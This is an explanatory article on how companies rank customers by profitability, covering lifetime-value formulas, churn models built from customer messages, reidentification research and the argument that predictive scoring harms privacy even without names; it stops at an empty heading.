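# Ranking customers by profitability without identifying them: methods, harms and regulation

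## What a customer value score is

A customer value score is a number that ranks a customer by the profit a company expects to make from them. Companies compute it from what customers buy, how much they cost to serve and how they behave, then use it to decide which customers to pursue, which to keep waiting on the phone and whose returns to refuse. Computing the score requires linking each customer's purchases to one another, but it does not require the customer's name. Once a company has trained a scoring model, it can also score people whose records were not in the training data.

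Customer scoring is older than the technology now used for it. Peter Fader, a marketing professor at the Wharton School who co-founded a scoring firm that Nike bought in 2018, said the practice was nearly half a century old in *Consumer Rating Algorithms Score Big with Businesses, Governments*, an article in Communications of the ACM. According to the same article, almost every consumer has a score at every major company they deal with. The article gives no source for this claim, which is hard to check because companies rarely publish their scores.

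Customer value scores are one kind of "consumer score", the name that Pam Dixon and Bob Gellman, two American privacy researchers, use for numbers that describe or predict a person's traits, habits or leanings. *The Scoring of America* (Dixon and Gellman, 2014) lists many such scores, including ones for profitability, health risk and fraud. Dixon and Gellman found that companies typically keep something about a score secret, whether its inputs, its range or its existence. They wrote the report as advocacy, but they acknowledge that scoring can benefit companies and sometimes the people scored.

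### Credit, fraud and churn scores

The best-known consumer score is the credit score. *What is a credit score?*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, defines it as a prediction of how someone will handle debt, such as whether they will repay a loan on time, which lenders derive from credit reports. It doesn't measure profitability, and customers with a lower risk of default can be less profitable. For example, a cardholder who clears the balance every month is a very safe borrower but may earn the bank almost nothing.

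A fraud score estimates whether a transaction or an applicant is genuine. A related score, the identity score, estimates whether customers are who they claim to be and does not consider how profitable they would be. Dixon pointed out in the news report *Little-known scores rank consumers' value* (2014) that people who have just married can get a very low identity score and then struggle to open a bank account.

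A churn score gives the probability that a customer will leave, or "churn". It does not show whether losing that customer would matter to the company, or whether an offer would persuade them to stay, since some people who are likely to leave will go whatever the company does.

In practice, a value score often includes other scores. *Modelling customer lifetime-value in the retail banking industry* (Cowan, Mercuri and Khraishi, 2023) describes a model that the British bank NatWest was using at the time. It takes the revenue from each product a customer holds and subtracts costs, including the loss the bank expects from default. Because credit risk is only one of several costs, a risky borrower who pays enough interest can still score higher than a safe one.

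### Customer lifetime value

Most value scores estimate customer lifetime value (CLV), which is the expected future profit from one customer, discounted to today. The Marketing Dictionary entry *Customer Lifetime Value* contrasts CLV with customer profit, which is what a relationship earned over a past period. A company can calculate customer profit from its accounts but has to forecast CLV. Discounting makes later money count for less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now.

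The simplest version rests on a few assumptions. The customer brings in the same margin *m* every year (revenue minus the cost of serving them), stays from each year to the next with the same probability *r*, the retention rate, and never returns after leaving. The company discounts at the rate *d* and receives the first margin now. Next year's margin arrives only if the customer stays, so today it is worth m × r/(1+d). The margin for the year after is worth m × (r/(1+d))², and so on without end. The sum of that series is

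CLV = m(1 + d) / (1 + d − r)

With d = 0.1, three customers come out as follows.

| Yearly margin (m) | Retention rate (r) | Multiple of margin | CLV |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.8 | 3.67 | $367 |
| $100 | 0.6 | 2.20 | $220 |
| −$20 | 0.8 | 3.67 | −$73 |

The $367 is the sum of $100 now, about $73 for next year, $53 for the year after, $38 for the year after that, and ever smaller amounts for later years. Lowering the retention rate from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the value by 40%, although the customer pays the same amount in every year they stay.

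The customer in the bottom row costs $20 a year more than they bring in, so the company loses more the longer they stay. If the retention rate were only 0.6, the expected loss would fall from $73 to $44. The Marketing Dictionary describes CLV as an upper limit on what a firm should spend to win a customer or avoid losing one. For someone with a negative CLV, that limit is below zero, and by this arithmetic the company gains when they leave.

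Published formulas differ on when the first payment arrives. The textbook chapter *Customer Lifetime Value* counts it immediately, as above, and gets the same multiple of 3.67. The Marketing Dictionary counts it at the end of the first year, and only if the customer has stayed, which makes the first customer in the table worth $267. The two results always differ by one year's margin. This does not change the order of customers with equal margins, but dollar figures from two companies cannot be compared without knowing which convention each uses.

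Assuming constant retention causes larger errors. In one subscription cohort in *Customer Lifetime Value*, 53% of customers stay past the first month. Of those, 85% stay past the second, and by the seventh month the retention rate is 97%. The rate can rise without any customer becoming more loyal, because the people most inclined to leave have already left. A company that applies one average rate to everybody will undervalue the customers who have stayed longest.

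### Estimating value from purchases

Companies don't observe an individual's retention rate, so they have to infer it from behavior. Fader names three facts as the core of the basic method: recency (how long ago the customer last bought), frequency (how often they buy) and monetary value (how much they spend each time).

The inference is hardest in ordinary retail, because shoppers can stop buying without telling the company, whereas a phone company knows the day a contract ends. *Estimating Individual Customer Lifetime Values with R* (Meierer, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual probabilistic approach, which marketers call a "buy-till-you-die" model. It assumes that each customer buys at random moments around a personal average rate until they stop for good, at a time the company cannot observe. Purchase and dropout rates vary between customers, and the model estimates the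 spread of each from all customers' purchase histories.

The model uses recency and frequency together. Suppose two shoppers both last bought three months ago, but one used to buy every week and the other twice a year. The gap is normal for the occasional shopper but strong evidence that the weekly shopper has left. The model uses such patterns to calculate how many more purchases to expect from each person, discounted to today. A separate model estimates the average amount per purchase, and multiplying the two results gives the customer's value.

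*Customer Lifetime Value* runs the procedure on a simulated shop with 1,500 customers. One customer has a 98% chance of being active, about 23 discounted future purchases to come and an expected $68 per purchase, for a total of $1,586. Another has a 44% chance of being active, about half a purchase to come and an expected $52 per purchase, for a total of $29. These figures measure spending, so the shop would have to multiply them by its margin to get profit. As Meierer and colleagues note, the basic models need only three columns of data: a customer identifier, the date of each transaction and its amount.

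Machine learning methods use more kinds of input and drop most of the assumptions about how people buy. A common design uses one model to predict whether a customer will buy in the coming period and another to predict how much they will spend if they do, then multiplies the results. Either model can use hundreds of facts about a person, as well as the text of their messages. The added complexity does not always improve results. *Customer Lifetime Value* cites a 2006 tournament of churn models in which modest gains in accuracy changed a marketing campaign's profit by six-figure sums, but also a 2007 comparison at an insurer in which simple models often matched or beat elaborate ones.

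### Training and targets

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs come close to answers the company already has. The target is the quantity the model is trained to predict. Choosing it is a business decision, and it determines what a high score means. A bank might train a model on its customer records as they stood at the end of 2024, using the profit from each customer in 2025 as the target, and then apply the model to today's records. If the target were instead whether the customer closed the account in 2025, the same records would yield a churn score.

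Developers set aside some customers during training and test the model on them, because a model can memorize its training examples and still predict poorly for everyone else. They also have to exclude any input that dates from after the moment of prediction. An account-closing fee, for example, shows that the customer has already left, so a model trained with it would do well in testing but poorly in real use, when the fee hasn't been charged yet.

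Cowan and colleagues built the NatWest model with data on about 21 million retail accounts from 2018 to 2021, drawn from more than 30 of the bank's systems. The inputs include balances, transactions, complaints, average house prices in the customer's area and the pages the customer visited in the mobile app. The version they describe covers affluent customers. They trained it on around 800,000 people and held back another 275,000 for testing.

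First, a decision tree sorts customers into 50 segments according to their current value and the products they hold, with one segment for people who have left. A second model estimates each customer's probability of moving into each segment over the next year, and a third estimates what the customer would be worth in that segment. Multiplying each worth by its probability and adding the results gives the customer's expected value. In an invented example, a customer with a 70% chance of staying in a segment where they are worth £200, a 20% chance of taking out a mortgage and being worth £1,000, and a 10% chance of leaving has an expected value of £340 for the year. Repeating the calculation produces a five-year forecast.

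In the most recent year, which the training data did not cover, the tenth of customers with the highest predicted value were worth 42 times as much as the tenth with the lowest. For an older method that used the same segments, the ratio was 14. Over two years the newer method's advantage was much smaller, with a ratio of 17 against 12. The bank had only three years of history, so nobody could test the five-year forecasts.

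### Measuring how well a model ranks

For many uses, the order of customers matters more than the dollar amounts. Suppose a model predicts profits of $300, $120 and −$40 from three customers, and the actual profits are $150, $60 and −$20. Every prediction is double the actual figure, but the ranking is correct, so a company that wants to phone its most profitable customer first would still call the right one.

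AUC (short for "area under the curve") is one of two measures of ranking that recur in this field. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose a churn model scores five customers. The two who later left had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who stayed had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The leaver has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one leaver and one stayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%.

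Top-decile lift is the rate of an outcome among the tenth of customers with the highest scores, divided by the rate among all customers. If 100 out of 1,000 customers leave, and 32 of them were among the 100 with the highest scores, the overall rate is 10%, the top-decile rate is 32%, and the lift is 3.2.

Cowan and colleagues report the same figure for a different outcome, the purchase of an investment product within a year. The top tenth of customers by predicted interest were 3.2 times as likely to buy one as the average customer, so this group contained about 32% of all the buyers. The top 40% had a lift of 1.8 and contained about 72% of them. Such figures are valuable to a marketing department, but they are rather weak evidence about any one person. If only 2% of all customers bought, a lift of 3.2 would mean that nearly 94% of the top tenth did not.

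Building such a model used to take a team of specialists, but software agents are starting to do this work. *AgentLTV* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The agents write a complete prediction program, run it, repair it when it crashes and study the results before proposing the next version. For a mobile game, they went through about 250 programs that used data from each player's first seven days after installation to predict the player's net revenue over 60 days. In one of two test periods, the winning program's rank correlation with the true order (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the best of ten existing models.

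On a public dataset of shoppers, there was almost no gain (0.649 against 0.645). One plausible reason for the difference is that the game had so many players with negative value, meaning the company had spent more on them than it got back. Most earlier models do not handle negative values explicitly. In the first period, 146,686 of the 426,412 players, or about a third, had negative value. Wu and colleagues report that the system is now in live use.

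### Names, pseudonyms and reidentification

The customer identifier in a purchase log can be an account number or a cookie, the small file a website uses to recognize a returning browser, instead of a name. Such an identifier is a pseudonym, which persists over time and lets a company recognize a person without naming them. Reidentification means linking a record stripped of its name back to the person it describes.

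Deleting customers' names does not prevent them from being identified, because ordinary facts that are harmless individually can identify a person when combined. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) calls these facts quasi-identifiers, to distinguish them from identifiers such as passport numbers. Its example is a well-known estimate that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population.

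In the classic demonstration, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov compared subscribers' film ratings, which Netflix had released without names for a prediction contest, with public profiles on the film site IMDb. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes their method, which measured how similar the ratings in two records were, picked the closest match, and accepted it only if the similarity passed a threshold. Ratings for a handful of films were enough to find a match. If the matched IMDb profile used a person's real name, the match also exposed the rest of their Netflix ratings.

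That attack needed tidy tables of ratings, but language models can now do the same with ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to identify 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts. This cost $1 to $4 per profile, and 90% of the agent's answers were correct, although these users had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages and were easier to find than most. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) traced 6 of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to the publications they discussed, with each attempt taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents. Sánchez and colleagues found people in Google search records with little effort, even after Alphabet, Google's parent company, had applied the European Commission's anonymization measures.

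## How models learn to rank customers from their messages

Customers' messages contain facts that a purchase log lacks. In an email or a call, a customer may mention a competitor's offer, haggle over a fee or explain why a payment is late, all of which are relevant to how much the company can expect to earn from that customer. To use these facts, a company turns the messages into numbers, pairs them with the same customers' later billing records, and trains a model on the pairs.

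In *Integrating the Voice of Customers through Call Center Emails*, Coussement and Van den Poel (2008) added customers' emails to a conventional churn model and found that this significantly improved its predictions.

### Preparing the text

Models can learn from emails, chat logs or recorded calls. Speech recognition software turns the calls into transcripts, which don't capture tone of voice. Models can also learn from survey answers. *The Incremental Value of Unstructured Data in Predicting Customer Churn* (de Haan and Menichelli, 2020) used written feedback from 50,000 customers of a European telecom provider.

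A company can delete names from the messages and keep a pseudonym, such as the account number, to match messages to bills. This affects the model's predictions very little, because a surname that occurs in only one customer's emails can't help predict what other customers will do, and the usual procedure discards rare words anyway.

Schatzmann, Heitz and Münch describe that procedure in *Churn prediction based on text mining and CRM data analysis* (2014), using anonymized emails and call transcripts from 20,191 customers of a Swiss telecom provider. They merged each customer's texts into one document to get one prediction per customer. They removed punctuation, spelled out acronyms and reduced words to their stems, so that "complained" and "complaint" counted as the same word. Then they dropped words that carry little information, such as "the" and "from", and words that rarely occurred.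 This left a table with one row per customer and one column for each of 12,105 words. Each cell held the word's count in that customer's document.

Most of those columns don't help predict churn. To find the useful ones, Schatzmann and colleagues compared how often each word occurred in the documents of people who left and people who stayed. Suppose "cancel" appeared in 30% of the leavers' documents and 5% of the stayers', while "invoice" appeared in 40% of both. "Cancel" would then rank near the top and "invoice" at the bottom. They kept only the highest-ranking words.

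Many systems also weight the counts, since a word that almost everybody uses reveals little about any one customer. A common weight, known as tf-idf, is

weight = (n / L) × (log(D / M) + 1)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs in a document, *L* is the document's length in words, *D* is the number of documents and *M* is the number of documents that contain the word. In a 50-word email that uses "cancel" and "account" twice each, *n*/*L* is 0.04 for both words. If 100 of 10,000 documents contain "cancel" and 5,000 contain "account", "cancel" gets a weight of 0.22 and "account" gets 0.07.

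### Embeddings and language models

Counting words ignores their order. "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" has the same word counts as "I want to switch from Salt to Swisscom", although Swisscom loses a customer in the first case and gains one in the second. (Both are Swiss phone companies.) Word counts also treat "cancel" and "terminate" as unrelated.

Embeddings help models handle synonyms. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for a word or passage so that similar meanings get similar lists. If customers who wrote "cancel" tended to leave, a model that uses embeddings can also give a high churn score to someone who writes "terminate".

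Large language models can take the whole sentence into account. A developer describes the task in ordinary words, and the model returns a label or a probability. The company doesn't need to supply labelled examples.

In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, Weisser and Lukassen (2026) tested all three methods on the same 231 short messages, mostly about Swiss telecom companies. They paired each message with one or more brands, which gave 317 decisions about whether the writer intended to leave the brand. They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found and equals 1 for a perfect result. Weighted word counts scored 0.62, sentence embeddings 0.65, and the best general language model, GPT-6.2 Sol, 0.94. Where the right answer depended on the brand, as with Swisscom and Salt, GPT-6.2 Sol was correct 94% of the time, the word-count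 model 60%, and the embedding model 51%, which is close to guessing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which had only about 250 labelled examples to learn from in each round. The messages have also been public since 2018, so the language models may have seen them in training. Crowd workers wrote them in a game-like setting, so messages from real customers may be harder to interpret.

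Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Sol cost 68 cents per 1,000 decisions. Weisser and Lukassen also tested typed decision models, which were first released in September 2026 and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The six best had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95, and one of them cost less than a cent per 1,000 decisions.

Language models can also turn a long call into a few labels. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) tests models on calls from Dialpad, a business phone company. Among other tasks, the models pick each call's purpose from a list of 30 and its outcome from another list of 30. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) includes a similar task, with outcomes such as "cancellation" and "payment / billing". Neither paper builds a customer score, but a company could store such labels in its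 customer table, next to the account balance.

### Attaching the target and training the model

The company now has a row of numbers for each customer, and it gets the target, the outcome the model learns to predict, from its billing records. Schatzmann and colleagues took up to six months of each customer's messages and used whether the customer canceled within the next 30 days as the target. A model of profit would use the customer's later margin instead.

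Training is then the same as for any other value score. Schatzmann and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. Other teams use logistic regression, which gives each column a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

Leavers are usually rare, so a model trained on the raw data could achieve high accuracy by predicting that everybody stays. Developers therefore often train on a sample with a larger share of leavers. This hardly affects the ranking, but it inflates the predicted probabilities of leaving. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of leavers and stayers gives a customer an 80% chance of leaving, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1.77% of real customers leave, the company has to multiply those odds by 0.0177/0.9823, which gives a corrected probability of 6.7%. Without this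 correction, the company will badly underestimate how long its customers will stay.

To score new messages, the company puts them through the same cleaning steps, computes the same columns and applies the finished formula. It then ranks customers by the result.

### An experiment at a European bank

De Caigny, Coussement and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Textual Information in Customer Churn Prediction Models*, ran what was probably the clearest public test of its time. Of a European bank's 607,125 customers, 66,642 had written to their advisors on its secure platform, sending 189,665 messages in French over ten months. The researchers predicted whether a customer would close every product with the bank in the following six months, which 1.77% of the message writers did. They do not mention removing names from the messages.

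For comparison, the researchers built a model from 37 facts in the bank's records, such as age, occupation, account balance and products held. They then added the messages in two ways. The older method began with 79,914 distinct terms, filtered them to fewer than 1,000 and compressed those into eight numbers per customer, which summarized the words that tended to occur together. The newer method, a convolutional neural network, started from word embeddings computed from the French Wikipedia, examined three to five neighboring words at a time, and learned patterns that came before customers left.

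The last column of the table multiplies the lift by the overall churn rate of 1.77%.

| Data used | AUC | Top-decile lift | Share of top tenth who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank records | 87.8% | 6.19 | 11.0% |
| Records and text, older method | 87.9% | 6.21 | 11.0% |
| Records and text, neural network | 89.9% | 6.87 | 12.2% |
| Text alone, older method | 54.1% | 1.27 | 2.2% |
| Text alone, neural network | 73.1% | 3.64 | 6.4% |

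The older method extracted almost nothing from the messages, probably because it compressed them without using data on who left. Its eight numbers therefore described what customers wrote about in general. The neural network was trained directly on who left, and it needed surprisingly few examples. The researchers took a third of the customers for training and kept only as many stayers as leavers, leaving roughly 390 of each.

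About 1,180 of the 66,642 message writers left. If the lifts held for all of them, the top tenth would contain about 730 of the leavers with bank records alone, 810 with the neural network's output added, and 430 with text alone. The messages helped, but the records were much more informative. Even with the best model, nearly 88% of the top tenth would be people who stayed. The improvement in AUC was statistically significant, while the improvement in lift narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.057).

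Text did better in the Swiss telecom study, where Schatzmann and colleagues found that messages alone predicted churn as well as a model with more than 300 variables from customer records. Combining the two raised accuracy by up to 8%. The time frame may explain part of the difference. A customer who will cancel within 30 days has probably started to talk about it, but one who will close a bank account in five months may not have thought of it yet.

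### From a churn estimate to a value score

Both studies predicted churn. To rank customers by profit, a company has to combine each customer's estimated probability of leaving with how much it earns from that customer. One way is to use the formula for customer lifetime value (CLV), where the retention rate is one minus the yearly probability of leaving.

The bank's figures show how much the risk of leaving can affect a customer's value. A 1.77% chance of leaving within six months corresponds to a yearly retention rate of about 96.5%. At that rate, a customer with a margin of €100 a year is worth about €814, using a discount rate of 10%. In the top tenth, where 12.2% leave within six months, yearly retention is about 77% and the same margin is worth €335. These estimates assume that the risk stays constant, which probably exaggerates the gap.

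The purchase models from the previous section can also use text. The software that Meierer and colleagues describe accepts other customer characteristics alongside the purchase history, and these could include a number computed from messages.

De Caigny and colleagues use CLV to judge whether a retention campaign pays. Leaving aside fixed costs, their formula for the profit per customer contacted is

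profit = q × (g × CLV + (1 − g) × c) − c − f

where *q* is the share of contacted customers who would otherwise leave, *g* is the share of those who accept the offer and stay, *c* is the cost of the offer and *f* is the cost of making contact. The formula assumes that everybody who was going to stay anyway takes the offer too. The bank put the average CLV at €1,500, the offer at €100 and the acceptance rate at 10%.

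In the best model's top tenth, *q* is 12.2%, and the campaign loses about €71 per customer before contact costs. Most of the money goes to people who weren't leaving. Adding the messages to the bank's records reduces the loss by just under €3 per customer. De Caigny and colleagues calculate only this reduction, and their published total is ten times too high because they don't account for the bank targeting only a tenth of its customers.

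At these rates, the offer pays for itself only if the customer's CLV is above roughly €7,300, so a company would want to rank customers by value as well as by risk. Nicolas Glady and his co-authors, who had support from the bank ING Belgium, similarly concluded from their work on churn and CLV that standard accuracy measures need revising because profit is what matters to a business.

### Predicting churn during a call

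*Call Me Maybe?*, an undated MIT student project by SriDaran and Wolf with the US cable company Comcast, applied newer methods to phone calls. Comcast already had a model that predicted churn from customer data and the reason for the call, and suggested offers to the agent. SriDaran and Wolf added embeddings of the call transcript and simpler facts, such as whether anyone mentioned a competitor. They were predicting whether the customer would choose to leave within seven days.

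They measured the result with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) score, the widest gap at any cutoff between the share of leavers and the share of stayers that the model ranks above it. If 80% of leavers but only 15% of stayers were above the best cutoff, the score would be 65. Comcast's existing model scored 43.8. Embedding each transcript as a whole raised this to 55.7, and summarizing the call with a language model before embedding it raised it to 59.1. Cutting the transcript into short segments and averaging their embeddings worked best, at 64.9, perhaps because embeddings work poorly on long texts.

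A version that runs during the call scored 61.9. After 100 words of conversation, it identified 11% more high-risk customers than the existing model, compared with 20% more once the call was over. Agents could then revise their offers mid-call. SriDaran and Wolf listed a formal trial as a future step, so these figures measure how well the model predicts, not whether it keeps customers.

At least one telecom provider has used a text classifier of this kind in production. According to Weisser and Lukassen, Sauter and colleagues (2026) compared the provider's classifier with GPT-4 on transcripts of customer service calls. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.95 without training on the provider's data, and the provider's classifier had 0.91. The test included only 28 cases of churn, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

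### Which signals carry the information

The most obvious signal is a customer saying that they want to leave. When a Comcast customer says "I need to cancel my service" and is gone a week later, the model has mostly detected a stated intention rather than predicted a departure. The bank study predicted departures further ahead, but some of its customers may also have written that they planned to leave. De Caigny and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results what kind of information the neural network extracted from the messages.

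Complaints are a less direct signal than stated intentions to leave, because many angry customers stay and some customers leave politely. In the messages that Weisser and Lukassen used, "I am fed up with you" does not count as an intention to leave. They also cite an earlier study of tweets, in which Amiri and Daumé found that sentiment analysis, which measures how positive or negative a text is, does not recognize such intentions.

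A customer who haggles by quoting a rival's price may leave if refused a discount, but will bring in less money if given one. SriDaran and Wolf wanted their model to direct better offers to people at high risk of leaving and avoid needless discounts for everyone else.

A company can also estimate what a customer costs to serve just by counting their messages. Suppose a customer brings in $100 a year before support costs and makes ten 12-minute calls a year. If a minute of an agent's time costs $1, support costs $120 and the company loses $20 a year. In the bank study, how and how often customers made contact had only about 2% of the weight in predicting churn. These factors would probably have more weight in a model trained to predict profit, because the cost of support is part of the profit calculation.

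Urgency and financial distress matter most when the company lends money. In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) studied 19,446 loans made through Prosper, a US website where individuals lend to one another. Of the borrowers, 35% later defaulted. Each had described themselves and their plans in a free text box. A model using only this text predicted default with an AUC of 66.7%, not far below the 70.7% of a model using financial and demographic data. Adding the text to that data improved the AUC by 2.64%. The text was especially helpful for predicting default among borrowers with low credit grades.

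Borrowers who later defaulted wrote more often about hardship, their family, God and the near future, and pleaded more for help. Netzer and colleagues illustrate this with two invented requests for $2,000 to repair a roof. One borrower mentions 25 years of marriage and two wonderful boys, asks for help and promises to pay the money back. The other says the roof leaks and that they pay their bills on time. In the model, the borrower who promises to repay is about eight times as likely to default, all else being equal.

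To estimate what the improvement was worth, Netzer and colleagues used each model to choose the 1,000 most promising loans and calculated the return on a hypothetical $1,000 investment in each. Including the text raised the return on the million dollars by $57,571. However, the loans were from 2007 and 2008, when a financial crisis was making debts harder to repay, and the same words may predict less in calmer years. The result also concerns only repayment, which is one part of a customer's value.

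### Personal facts that come along unasked

In the loan study, borrowers requesting loans on Prosper also used its open-ended text box to write about their marriages, children and religion. Customers reveal similar facts when they tell a bank or a phone company that they paid late because of a divorce, an illness or a lost job. Deleting their names does not remove these facts from the messages. If the facts help predict the target, the model will learn to use them, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

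A model can also learn about customers from their writing style, even when the content is trivial. Netzer and colleagues review earlier studies that predicted age, gender, education and income from people's writing. People who often use long words tend to have more education, and spelling mistakes correlate with income. Style also varies with personality. In one study of more than 1,000 students, extroverts used more words for positive emotions, and more neurotic students used "I" and "me" more often. These patterns are averages across many people and can easily be wrong about one person. A model that relies on them will still move that person up or down the list, and it can put speakers of some dialects at a disadvantage in the same way.

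Netzer and colleagues tested whether the loan texts were only a proxy for demographics. Their comparison model already included each borrower's age bracket, gender and race, as far as human coders could judge them from profile pictures, and adding the text still improved its predictions. The text therefore contained predictive information beyond those traits. It may also have contained information about the traits themselves, and a model that uses text alone has no separate variables to account for the influence of age or race.

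Language models make it easier to deliberately extract personal facts from text. An agent built by Lermen and colleagues identified Hacker News users from personal details in their ordinary prose. A company that already uses a language model to check messages for signs that a customer intends to leave could add a sentence to the prompt asking it to guess each writer's income or health. The guesses might often be wrong, but they would cost almost nothing.

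It can be hard to tell which facts a score reflects. *Transforming customer care* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, treats predicting churn and understanding it as separate goals that call for different uses of the data. One version of the bank's model reduced everything a customer had written in ten months to a single probability. An employee could not tell from that number alone whether the customer had complained about a fee or mentioned a cancer diagnosis.

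## Why the ranking needs no reidentification

Deleting names from customers' messages makes the writers harder to identify, but does little to stop a company from ranking them, or people who have never written to it.

### Intrusion, reidentification and prediction

In *Predictive privacy* (2023), the AI ethicist Rainer Mühlhoff distinguishes three threats that have dominated data protection debates at different times.

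| Threat | Prominent since | How it works | What it attacks | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1960 | Someone hacks or leaks data | Confidential data | Data security |
| Reidentification | 1990 | Someone links unnamed records to people | Anonymity in published datasets | Differential privacy, federated learning |
| Prediction | 2010 | A model estimates unknown facts from patterns in many people's data | Fairness and equal treatment | Predictive privacy |

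(Federated learning trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place. Differential privacy is explained below.)

Suppose a phone company keeps a file of customer complaints. An intruder could steal the file. If the company published the complaints without names, someone could reidentify a customer by working out who wrote one of them. In prediction, the company trains a model on the complaints and uses it to estimate which of its other customers will cost more than they bring in. This involves no theft, and the complaints stay as anonymous as they were.

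Mühlhoff considers prediction the largest of these threats because a company that has a model can apply it to another million people at almost no cost. The model can also infer information that nobody ever recorded, and that a thief therefore could not have stolen.

Mühlhoff introduced the term "predictive privacy" in the 2021 article *Predictive privacy*. Under its definition, a company violates a person's predictive privacy if it uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about that person, without their knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. "Sensitive information" explicitly includes expected profit, so a customer value score can qualify. Mühlhoff includes it because a company can easily present personal information as a business figure. For example, an insurer could predict someone's likelihood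 of developing cancer and call the result an "insurance risk coefficient".

The 2023 article also defines predictive privacy as the protection of a whole community against the predictive power of large data processors. On this view, regulators should start with how companies build models, before anyone uses them on a particular person.

### The argument in three premises

The privacy scholars Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum had already argued in 2014, in Communications of the ACM's *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, that even perfect anonymity would not protect people against this use of data. Their argument and Mühlhoff's can be combined into three premises:

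1. People value anonymity because it keeps others from treating them according to facts about them.
2. A model trained on unnamed records can estimate such facts about anyone whose ordinary data it receives.
3. A company can act on the estimate when it knows the customer only by a pseudonym, or only as the person on the line or on the website right now.

If all three are true, preventing reidentification does not prevent the treatment that people wanted anonymity to protect them from.

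Barocas and Nissenbaum's main example is the US retailer Target's pregnancy score. Some customers had revealed that they were pregnant by using Target's baby shower registry. Analysts compared these customers' purchase histories with everyone else's to find what was distinctive about them. They then searched the other customers' records for similar purchases to find who else was likely to be pregnant.

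The calculation never uses names. In an invented example, 2% of customers are pregnant, and 40% of them buy unscented lotion in a given month, compared with 5% of other customers. A customer who buys the lotion then has a 14% chance of being pregnant, seven times the average. A real model would combine many such products.

Barocas and Nissenbaum call it the "tyranny of the minority" when a few people's disclosures about themselves expose everyone who shares their more visible traits. A customer gains little by keeping quiet about a pregnancy if enough others have registered theirs. Any one person's refusal matters less as the people who consent more closely resemble the whole population.

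This depends on the volunteers being reasonably typical. If registry users are richer than other expectant parents, or more often expecting a first child, the rule will work less well for those other parents. If an entire group refused to volunteer, that could therefore affect how accurately its members are scored, but it might not help them, since the company might keep scoring them with a model that fits them badly.

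### What anonymity protects

People also want anonymity for other reasons. Someone may not want the neighbors to know about an illness, regardless of what they would do with the information. In 1999, Nissenbaum argued that what matters is whether others can reach you, even if they know who you are. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) raises the objection that this view is too narrow, because the effort of staying out of reach of people who have identified you can itself do harm.

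The first premise is therefore only partly true, but that is enough for the argument. Deleting customers' names still makes them better protected against exposure. Barocas and Nissenbaum accept that pseudonyms make it harder for an outsider to confront someone with embarrassing facts, and they say explicitly that anonymity has some role in protecting privacy. But they argue that it does nothing about how the company itself treats customers, including which offers it shows them.

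### Recognizing a customer without a name

A company can't give one customer worse service unless it can tell that customer apart from the others, but a pseudonym is enough for that. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that online companies that claim to keep only anonymous records usually still use pseudonyms. A shop that knows a browser only by its cookie can see that nine orders came from it and seven were returned, and can stop showing it discounts. If the customer is on the phone or browsing the site, the company doesn't need a persistent identifier, because the score only has to last until the call or visit ends.

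Stopping a shop from linking a customer's purchases would do more to prevent this kind of ranking than deleting names. If a shopper pays cash at a different branch each time, the shop can't connect the purchases and has very little to put into a model. Deleting cookies or replacing identifiers every day has a similar effect, because it removes the purchase history that most value scores depend on.

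### Smoking, cancer and the prediction gap

Many computer scientists reject the idea that learning about a population violates anyone's privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S, a 40-year-old, smokes can conclude that he has an elevated risk of cancer. The studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers made the discovery before he was born. If studies like these did violate privacy, all of science would be an attack on it.

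*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same point about measuring privacy loss. One traditional method compares what an observer could learn about a person with and without a data release, so it counts any general discovery as a violation.

Mühlhoff also cites the link between smoking and cancer as an example of beneficial knowledge. The disagreement is about using such knowledge to predict what will happen to an individual, which Mühlhoff calls crossing the "prediction gap" and thinks needs justification. A study describes smokers as a group, but an insurer that raises Mr. S's premium is acting on a prediction about one person.

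Both sides can therefore accept that the insurer learned about Mr. S from other people's data and treated him accordingly. They disagree about whether to call this a privacy violation, but the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. Mr. S is better off than most scored customers in one respect, because he knows that smoking counts against him. A caller whose choice of words lowers their value score can't tell which words did it.

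The computer scientists Han and Wang question the standard view in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. They note that differential privacy assumes that learning about one record from other records is not a violation, and argue that such inferences, if accurate enough, could disclose private information about an individual.

### When the prediction is wrong

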